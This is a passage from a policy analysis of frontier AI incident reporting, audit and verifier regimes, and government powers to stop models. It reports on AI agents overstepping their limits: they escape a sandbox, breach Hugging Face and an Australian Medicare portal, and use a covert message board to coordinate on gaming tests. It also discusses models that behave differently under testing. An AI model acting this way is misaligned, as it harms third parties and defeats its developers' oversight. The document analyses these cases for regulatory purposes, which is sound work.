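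In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a great deal to keep them anonymous.

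FRONTIER would require the reports to go to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. The Under Secretary would report to Congress and the president every year, starting by 1 January 2028. In the EU, reports go to the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

SB 53 and FRONTIER do not require developers to tell the victim of an incident, or officials to warn other developers that might have the same weakness. California's list of permitted recipients for incident reports does not include victims or foreign governments, so the office may lack clear authority to share a report with them.

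### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, according to the company's account quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse requests for help with hacking.

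The agents were supposed to work in a *sandbox*, a closed environment without internet access. They found a previously unknown vulnerability in an intermediary server for software packages and used it to get online, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and another previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

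KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that the outside investigator METR counted 1,200 agents in the episode, and that the agents used a covert message board to discuss how to pass the tests. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to a complaint that California later filed against OpenAI, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attack lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

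Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, said so publicly the next day, and published a full report on 26 August.

The breach caused far less than $1 billion in damage and no reported injuries, so it does not fit SB 53's second category of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk, or its third, loss of control causing death or injury. Any theft of weights would also have had to injure someone to qualify. The state concluded that the breach did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

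It is less clear whether the breach falls under the category for deception. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although the public broadcaster KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. OpenAI could answer that any hacking test prompts a model to get around security. A stronger defence would be that the agents broke through the controls without deceiving anyone. The covert message board is some evidence against that defence, though agents can use an unapproved channel without meaning to mislead their developer. The state would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the breach qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August.

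New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect in 2027, so neither applied to the breach. Kodama and Chen describe RAISE as quite similar to SB 53, so the outcome under it would probably have been the same. If the breach did count as a reportable incident, the deadline under RAISE would have been 23 July.

Had the FRONTIER bill been law, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach as a loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute disputed that description. She argued that people were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy, in a task that OpenAI had directed the models to do and given them access to carry out. A faulty reward explains why the agents behaved as they did. But they left the sandbox and attacked another company without OpenAI's authorisation, and OpenAI did not stop them, which fits the ordinary meaning of losing control.

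The 72 hours would have ended on 23 July at the latest, but they might have ended earlier because the federal deadline depends on the facts a company has. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI's staff already had enough evidence then, the 72 hours would have started before 20 July.

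OpenAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, and the incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. An initial report would have been due on 25 July, counting five days from 20 July. How the Code applies to the unreleased model is less clear, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August.

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all of these deadlines. In this case a legal duty would mainly have helped by giving officials more detail, since the public knew about the breach almost as soon as OpenAI did.

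### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

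SB 53 probably did not require a report here either. The loss of control would count only if it had caused a death or injury, and nobody has reported one. The deception category would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls or monitoring. OpenAI did not notice for about two months, but that does not prove deception, because it may not have been looking.

Under FRONTIER, read the same way as in the Hugging Face case, the access would have counted as a loss of control. Even if OpenAI learned of it only on 31 August, the 72 hours would have run out on 3 September. Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach discovered on 31 August would have required a report by 5 September. Kodama and Chen mention no exception for harm outside Europe, though the Commission might consider an attack on an Australian website outside its remit.

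| Text | Hugging Face: report due? | Medicare portal: report due? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state; 4 August if the deception category applied | Probably not |
| RAISE | Not yet in force; probably the same answer as SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline | Not yet in force; probably not |
| FRONTIER, if it had been law | Yes, by 23 July | Yes, by 3 September at the latest |
| EU Code | Probably, by 25 July | Probably, by 5 September at the latest |

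A report to American or European officials might not have reached Australia. The agency that ran the portal needed to know what the agents had seen and whether they had left a way back in. A duty to notify the victim within the same 72 hours would have helped the agency more than a confidential report in Washington.

The longer delay was between June and August, and no reporting deadline would have shortened it, because every deadline described here runs from when the company learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its agents closely will discover more incidents and owe more reports than one that does not.

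OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases fit that definition. The wording Engadget quotes would require only monitoring, so legislators would still have to add a duty to report the findings.

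### How much goes unreported

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November under the state's consumer protection law and its rules on public nuisance. The complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during tests, and that it had made 27 of these incidents public.

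These are OpenAI's own reports of losing control, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Bonta said the company had not given detailed information about dozens of them (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not answered the state's detailed questions. A company spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

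In similar incidents, models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems, and OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those cases. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that the state had designed the law "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

California learned of the 80 incidents through an investigation that followed a very public breach, and might not have asked about them otherwise. That is a good reason to drop the injury requirement for reporting loss of control, at least when a model gets into somebody else's computers. Such cases reveal failed safeguards before anyone is killed.

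### Trade secrets, excess reports and unread reports

Companies worry that reports will expose trade secrets. An incident report may describe how a company trains its agents or isolates them, and an unrepaired weakness would interest attackers as much as competitors. SB 53 and FRONTIER provide confidential channels and strictly limit who may read the reports. The reports also require little detail, so a company can usually explain that an agent escaped without disclosing the method. But confidentiality keeps the reports from outside researchers, who often find mistakes that a small government office would miss. Officials could publish a fuller account a few months later, once the company had repaired the weakness.

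Lawsuits may be a stronger reason for companies to keep quiet. Bonta's complaint relies partly on incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators, and lawyers at other companies have probably noticed. The incident-reporting provisions of SB 53 and FRONTIER do not stop the government from using a report against the company that filed it. Legislators could bar penalties based only on a prompt and honest report, but let officials punish the underlying conduct if they prove it with other evidence. That would encourage candour but make some cases harder to win.

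A broad definition could also produce too many reports. If ten developers each had 80 reportable losses of control a year, the Under Secretary would receive 800 reports, about three every working day. Someone who understood the system involved would have to read each one. Developers would file the same form for an agent that tried a forbidden command and failed as for one that broke into a hospital's computer systems.

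Graded deadlines like the EU's could reduce the burden. A law could require a report within 72 hours when a model enters an outsider's system, someone steals weights, or the danger continues. Companies could list less serious cases in their quarterly summaries. California's injury requirement also reduces the number of reports, but it excludes the Hugging Face breach as well as the failed command.

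Another drawback of a 72-hour deadline is that early reports are often wrong. OpenAI had only preliminary findings on 21 July and took another five weeks to publish a full account. A short first report followed by a longer one, as in the EU Code, suits such cases better than a single report after 15 days, because the first lets officials warn others and the later one can explain the cause.

One incident may also trigger reports to several governments. SB 53 partly addresses this duplication by letting California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. A developer that follows it then complies with California's incident rules. The designated federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so the state could save companies some paperwork but learn about incidents only second-hand.

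Even a manageable number of reports is useless if nobody analyses them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises this concern about the quarterly summaries, which companies must file even when nothing has changed. Company staff could spend time producing documents that obscure the real risks. To reduce that work, companies could be allowed to file a one-line notice of "no change", provided that they still had to explain any new model, new permission or weakened safeguard.

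Officials also need a way to decide which reports to read first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. It also urges the state to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. A one-paragraph "short and plain" description is a poor basis for judging whether the same failure could happen at another company. The office could begin by asking whether the model is still active, whether it reached an outsider's systems, and whether other developers use the same software. Its staff would need to be able to call the company's engineers and get answers, but SB 53's reporting provisions don't expressly give them that right.

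## Outside audits and licensed verifiers

Officials can rarely tell from a developer's reports alone whether the reports are accurate, so some laws and bills require developers to pay outsiders to check. People use "audit" for two different checks. In a *compliance audit*, an outside firm examines whether a company followed its own safety framework. In an *adequacy assessment*, an outside body judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

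A compliance audit and an adequacy assessment could produce different results for the hypothetical company that tested amateurs on a laboratory procedure. Under the looser version of its framework, the company could release the model without a filter because the measured ratio of 1.6 was below the threshold of 2. A compliance auditor would report no violation, but an adequacy assessor could object that 60 volunteers are too few to rule out a true ratio above 2, and could recommend a filter.

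Illinois' SB 315 requires only the compliance audit, and Levi and colleagues describe it as the first state law to require one. The federal FRONTIER bill would require the audit for large developers, and both the audit and an adequacy assessment for very large ones. California and New York require neither. The law firm Akerman writes that those two states have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

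| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries | Compliance with the company's framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
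| Who may do it | A competent firm with no financial interest in the company | Same as SB 315 | An organization with a federal licence |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | A report at least every six months |

### The compliance audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer in Illinois to hire an independent auditor of its choice every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have shown competence and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the findings. FRONTIER would copy these rules almost word for word.

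The Illinois audit is broader than the federal one because it covers everything in the act's section on frameworks, including the transparency reports, the summaries of internal use and the ban on false statements. The federal auditor would check only whether the company followed its framework. A company that followed its framework but published a misleading transparency report could pass the federal audit and fail the Illinois one.

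Federal auditors would have better access. FRONTIER entitles them to timely access to records, staff and computer systems, whereas SB 315 mentions only "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. A company in Illinois might argue that "materials" does not include interviews with its engineers. An auditor who could only read documents might never discover, for example, that a monitoring system described in the framework does not cover one of the company's services.

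Both texts let the company impose security rules on the auditor, including a requirement to work on company premises and bans on copying or even note-taking. These rules protect model weights and trade secrets, but an auditor without notes or copies will find it hard to defend a finding that the company later disputes.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

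Illinois officials receive only the redacted version. FRONTIER is inconsistent on this point. One clause entitles the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to see the redacted report on request, but another requires companies to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Congress could fix this by deleting the first clause's reference to redactions.

Neither text sets a date by which the auditor must finish. The company must hire an auditor each year, but the 30-day period starts only when it receives the report, so a slow audit could delay publication for a long time. The first audits may also contain little. In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started work that month would have almost no conduct to examine.

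A compliance audit is most useful when the framework contains specific promises, because it is hard to check whether a company has kept a vague one. SB 315 lists the subjects a framework must cover, but its section on frameworks does not provide for regulations setting minimum requirements for each subject. FRONTIER does provide for such regulations, which would give auditors more to check.

### How the adequacy assessment would work

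FRONTIER calls the bodies that make adequacy assessments *independent verification organizations*. Applicants for a licence submit a plan to the Under Secretary that describes their tests and methods, how they will prescribe corrections and check that companies make them, and how they will keep up with new technology. The plan must also list the technical qualifications of their staff and any subcontractors. Panels of experts on particular risks may advise on whether to grant the licence.

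Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding that it has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find every element of the applicant's plan adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, which the bill defines by whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No applicant could meet a literal reading of the second condition, because a verifier recommends corrections but cannot make a company carry them out. The drafters probably meant that the plan must be good enough to detect inadequate safeguards.

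A very large developer then hires one of the licensed verifiers and must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules here too, but they must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. If a company refused to show the verifier its internal monitoring logs, the verifier would have to describe the refusal in its report, which goes to the government.

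The verifier assesses the company continuously, covering both released models and internal use. It decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company therefore cannot ask for changes before officials see the text. If the company receives a report on 1 March, the deadlines are as follows:

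- **15 March:** The company tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
- **22 March:** The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- **31 March:** The company sends the Under Secretary its framework, the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If an official thinks the company has redacted too much, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within 30 days and may read the full report to do so. The bill does not state what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction improper.

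If a verifier learns between regular reports that new information or a change in a model has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or to check whether a second one reproduces the original findings.

If the verifier decides that a model's safeguards are so poor that they pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. In less urgent cases, the verifier recommends corrections, though the Under Secretary's regulations must specify when a company has to make them.

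The company does not need the verifier's approval to release a model. It could release one the day after a favourable report and replace it before the next report. The verifier can write an extra report in time only if it knows the release is coming. Congress could require the company to tell its verifier a few weeks before each release, without giving the verifier a veto.

### When a verifier loses its licence

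The Under Secretary's regulations must require revocation of a licence in six situations:

- The verifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- It loses its independence from the industry.
- A model that it verified does not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaches its other obligations under the bill.

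The fourth ground makes the verifier responsible for results as well as procedure. The bill gives the verifier a defence if it reported the relevant weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the company did not make them.

This gives verifiers a reason to report problems that a client would prefer to hide, but also a reason to report too many. A verifier that finds three serious weaknesses and forty trivial ones may list all of them to protect its licence, leaving officials to work out which ones matter. It might even recommend something the company would never accept, such as ending all internal use of its models, because the company's refusal would later help excuse the verifier. The signed opinion on the company's response limits this tactic somewhat, because a verifier that accepts a more moderate correction as adequate shares responsibility for the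 result. Officials will also notice if it rejects every practical correction.

The threat of revocation is weak if officials discover failures only through disasters. Suppose a lax verifier approves models that together carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. There is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe will occur in ten years, and the verifier will look as competent as a careful one. Officials would need to repeat a sample of its tests to tell the difference. The power to order extra assessments would let them do so, but the bill does not require them to use it.

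Revocation is also a drastic penalty. If there were only two or three verifiers, an official might hesitate to close one and leave several developers without an assessor. Fines and temporary suspensions would be easier to use, but the bill's penalty clauses for verification cover developers and contain no fine for a verifier, even one that knowingly misrepresents its findings. Other federal laws against false statements might apply.

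### Who chooses and pays

Under both SB 315 and FRONTIER, the company chooses and pays its own outside auditor. An auditor who is too strict may lose the contract to a more accommodating one, so auditors have an incentive to be lenient from their first report.

Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, because the companies and banks that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that packaged mortgages into securities could take them to whichever agency would give the best rating, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Another cause was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, but an agency that used a more cautious model would have lost business.

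Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, and earned slightly more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of directors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

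AI verifiers may depend on individual clients even more than large accounting firms do. Suppose six developers are in FRONTIER's top tier and three verifiers share them equally. Each verifier would have two clients and lose half its income if one left. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can usually afford to lose one. The verifier must also prove its independence from the AI industry, although most of its income would presumably come from that industry.

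Feedback on AI audits is also worse than feedback on credit ratings or financial audits. Investors find out within a few years how many highly rated bonds defaulted, and shareholders who relied on false accounts can often sue. But an AI developer's safeguards might be inadequate for a long time without anyone outside the company knowing.

Legislators could reduce the conflict of interest in several ways.

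Rules on fees are the most common remedy. SB 315 and FRONTIER's compliance-audit provision both forbid payments that depend on the result. FRONTIER's section on adequacy assessments contains no such ban, so the Under Secretary would have to include one in the conflict-of-interest regulations. Such a ban does not stop a company from replacing a strict verifier the next year. Fixed-length contracts that the company could end early only with the Under Secretary's consent would protect one better.

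*Assignment by government* would remove the company's choice of verifier. Developers could pay into a fund, and the Under Secretary would assign verifiers to companies and pay them from it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered a similar system for rating mortgage securities and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never adopted it. Under assignment, verifiers would have less financial reason to be lenient. But they would have to please the official who assigned the work, and that official might assign a company a verifier who knows little about its technology. Neither SB 315 nor FRONTIER provides for assignment.

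*Rotation* limits how long an outsider depends on one client. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, and the EU requires listed companies to change audit firms periodically. With only three AI verifiers, changing firms would be difficult, and a new team might need months to understand the developer's systems. Rotating the lead assessor within a firm would be more practical, though the firm would still have a financial interest in keeping the client.

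*Liability* would make a careless verifier pay for the harm it failed to prevent. FRONTIER, by contrast, would make a licensed verifier immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, even if its negligence contributed to them. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. A verifier that followed its obligations and the applicable regulations could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

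The reason for this immunity is that one catastrophe could produce claims many times larger than a verifier's assets, and a firm that could not buy insurance might never enter the market. But full immunity for negligence goes further than necessary. Congress could cap damages at several times a verifier's yearly fees, so that the verifier would still have something to lose but could buy insurance. The bill does not give compliance auditors the same immunity.

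### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a process for the state to designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. FRONTIER uses the same name, but a Californian organization has no power to demand access to a company, and no company has to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the system as voluntary.

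To qualify, an auditor must show technical expertise and independence from the companies it assesses. It may charge market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records or weak cybersecurity. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

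A company might volunteer for such an audit because it could help the company's defense in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use it as evidence of care, but the victim could still win. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits for compliance with state law. The final law's definition of an audit mentions only controls necessary for compliance with state law, which makes the distinction between compliant and adequate controls less clear.

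From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or carrying out an audit of a company's AI controls under state law without registering with the same agency. A voluntary audit of whether a developer complies with SB 53 would probably count. The registration requirements in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are fairly light. An auditor provides its business details, any certifications, a description of its services and the standards it uses, but need not pass an exam.

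Registered auditors must follow stricter rules on conflicts of interest than those in SB 315. They may not audit systems they helped to build. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was employed by the company within the past 12 months and had a material role in the work being audited. They also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Legislators removed an earlier provision that banned auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, so auditors can still hope to be hired after the audit.

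Licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules count as meeting the requirements for independence and report contents. This avoids duplication, but accountants are mostly experienced in checking records and controls, so they would need to hire specialists to judge a test for biological weapons.

The agency estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to *AB 1405* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The law lets the agency recover its costs through fees. If 50 auditors split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could deter small specialist teams from registering.

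Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the two laws as infrastructure for later audit requirements. She told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### OpenAI's support for mandatory audits

OpenAI endorsed both Californian bills on the day Newsom signed them. They were among four state bills the company supported, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the same day for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). The company's requests to Congress include testing standards and independent assessments of the most advanced systems, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

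Lehane later told legislators in Washington that OpenAI supported FRONTIER's requirement for an independent judgement of adequacy. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, though it did not endorse the whole bill.

Observers have questioned OpenAI's motives. When the company asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had broken with the assumption that companies always want less regulation. One possible motive is to gain an advantage over small rivals, since rules with a fixed cost burden them more than large ones. That could apply to FRONTIER's compliance audit, which some developers with little revenue would also need. It explains OpenAI's support for the adequacy assessment less convincingly, because that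 assessment would fall on OpenAI and its largest competitors.

OpenAI would also gain from a single national rule. In its federal blueprint, it offers to accept outside assessment and auditing, among other duties, if Congress pre-empts state laws on frontier safety, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. How much the public would benefit from that exchange depends largely on how strict the federal assessments are.

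### Private verifiers or government assessors

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that legislators cannot write detailed tests for a technology that changes faster than the law. In its statement welcoming FRONTIER, Fathom (2026) proposes that government instead set the goal and license competing organizations to find the best ways of measuring whether companies meet it. Verifiers that did poor work would lose their licences. Fathom also wants officials to be able to make companies correct weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

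Verifiers would probably compete to understand developers' systems, work quickly and protect their secrets, because developers might want all of these. But a developer might also want a verifier that finds few problems, so competition could reward leniency too. Fathom's model therefore relies on officials to withdraw licences from lenient verifiers, which they can do only if they know enough to recognise poor work.

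Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets six minimum conditions for a federal law. Developers must not be the only ones who write the standards, and government must have the final authority to set and enforce them. Models must pass substantive testing before release, and there must be a clear procedure for restricting dangerous ones. Independent assessors must verify that companies meet the standards. Any pre-emption of state law must be narrow, and Congress should not pre-empt any state law unless the federal law meets the other conditions.

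On the fifth condition, ARI argues that government should do these assessments first, because no independent private market for them exists yet. It could hand them over to approved private bodies as those bodies mature, but would have to keep the power to act when they fail. FRONTIER only partly meets this condition. The Under Secretary licenses verifiers and can order extra assessments, but has no duty to assess a company if nobody qualifies for a licence.

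The bill would require very large developers to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The duty never begins if nobody obtains a licence. But once one small organization is licensed and can take a single client, the deadline starts to run for every very large developer, and most of them may have nobody to hire. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Congress would learn of a shortage from these reports but would still need to pass a law to fix it.

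Government assessors would not depend on fees from the companies, and they could use classified information about weapons. But they would be exposed to political pressure, and agencies usually pay technical staff less than AI companies do. A mixed system might work best at first. Officials could do the first assessments and publish their methods. Private verifiers could then take over the routine work, while officials repeated a sample of it.

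### Assessors and tests

A verifier needs auditors as well as experts in model training, cybersecurity and biological weapons. Many of these experts work for the developers or did until recently. A strict rule on independence would exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates, while a loose one would let them assess the work of former colleagues. FRONTIER's provision for subcontractors helps a little, since a verifier could hire a biologist for only one part of an assessment, though the subcontractor would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest.

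Tests are a harder problem because the auditing standards that SB 315 refers to can guide an auditor in planning the work, selecting records and documenting findings, but they do not establish how many failed attempts to get around a filter prove that it is safe. If a verifier makes 500 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If criminals then made 10,000 similar attempts, up to about 60 might succeed.

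More attempts would narrow that uncertainty, but they would not help if the testers had overlooked a better method of attack or if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. A verifier can examine the company's data and question its staff about such problems, but cannot yet rule them out.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's federal blueprint has the same weakness, because several of its main requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. It describes the blueprint as a sequence of steps that looks like a list of separate duties. Mandating audits before the methods exist might encourage people to develop them, but the early audits would give less assurance than the word "audit" suggests.

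One response is to label audits by how much they can establish. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues for outside audits of all leading developers and has proposed graded levels of assurance. The lowest level would be a short review with limited access, and the highest would be thorough enough to detect deliberate deception by the company. SB 315 and FRONTIER require reports that describe the auditor's methods, but a standard label would be easier for the public to understand.

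The Hugging Face breach suggests what each check might achieve. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, which a verifier probably would not have found either. But a verifier with access to OpenAI's systems could have asked what would happen if the closed environment failed, and whether anyone would notice agents on the internet. It could then have recommended live monitoring and a second barrier. A compliance auditor would have reported a lack of monitoring only if OpenAI's framework had promised it.

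## Powers to restrict or stop a model

An auditor or verifier can tell officials that a model is dangerous but cannot make the company stop using it. Several proposals would give government that power. The table lists them from narrowest to widest.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not specified | No end date | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
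| FRONTIER, provisional order | Preliminary view that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Up to 45 days | Hearing in the department |
| FRONTIER, final order | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Company must show that the order is arbitrary or unlawful | 90 days, renewable | Federal court in Washington |
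| Senate draft | Government judges a model unsafe to release | Under negotiation | Unknown | Unknown | Federal court |
| EU AI Act | Commission thinks a restriction necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Commission must give reasons | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| Licensing | Company wants to train or release a model | Licensing agency | Company | Until the agency approves | Depends on the law |
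| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training above 10^25 operations (pause); superhuman or world-threatening ability (ban) | Congress, then a new department | Company, when it seeks approval | Pause until the department is ready; ban permanent | Unclear |

### A duty to keep an off switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would require companies to maintain a working way to stop their AI systems. A company would have to be able to stop a system from producing answers, cut off one or all users, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days and would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a hospital to an earlier version.

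The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A software firm that sells a product built on someone else's model could meet these tests without having trained anything.

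If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. At those prices the bill's threshold is close to FRONTIER's. But if rental prices halved, the same run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the bill. The department could correct for this because it must update the definitions every year.

Officials could order a company to use the off switch only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A system causes one if it sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides an ability or action from monitoring, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage also counts. The conduct must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Without that exclusion, a laboratory could face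 a government order if its own test showed that a model resisted shutdown.

The exclusion might also cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The sponsors can't have had the breach in mind, because their draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed it. Officials could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" isn't limited to controlled environments, and that it earned nothing from the unreleased model. The sponsors could settle the dispute over controlled environments by excluding a test only while the model stays inside the test environment.

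A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check this, inspecting the premises if necessary. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The request does not suspend the order. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not require the Secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed.

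### Emergency orders under FRONTIER

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text of FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before any harm occurs, and against any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. An order could be narrow, for example barring one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard.

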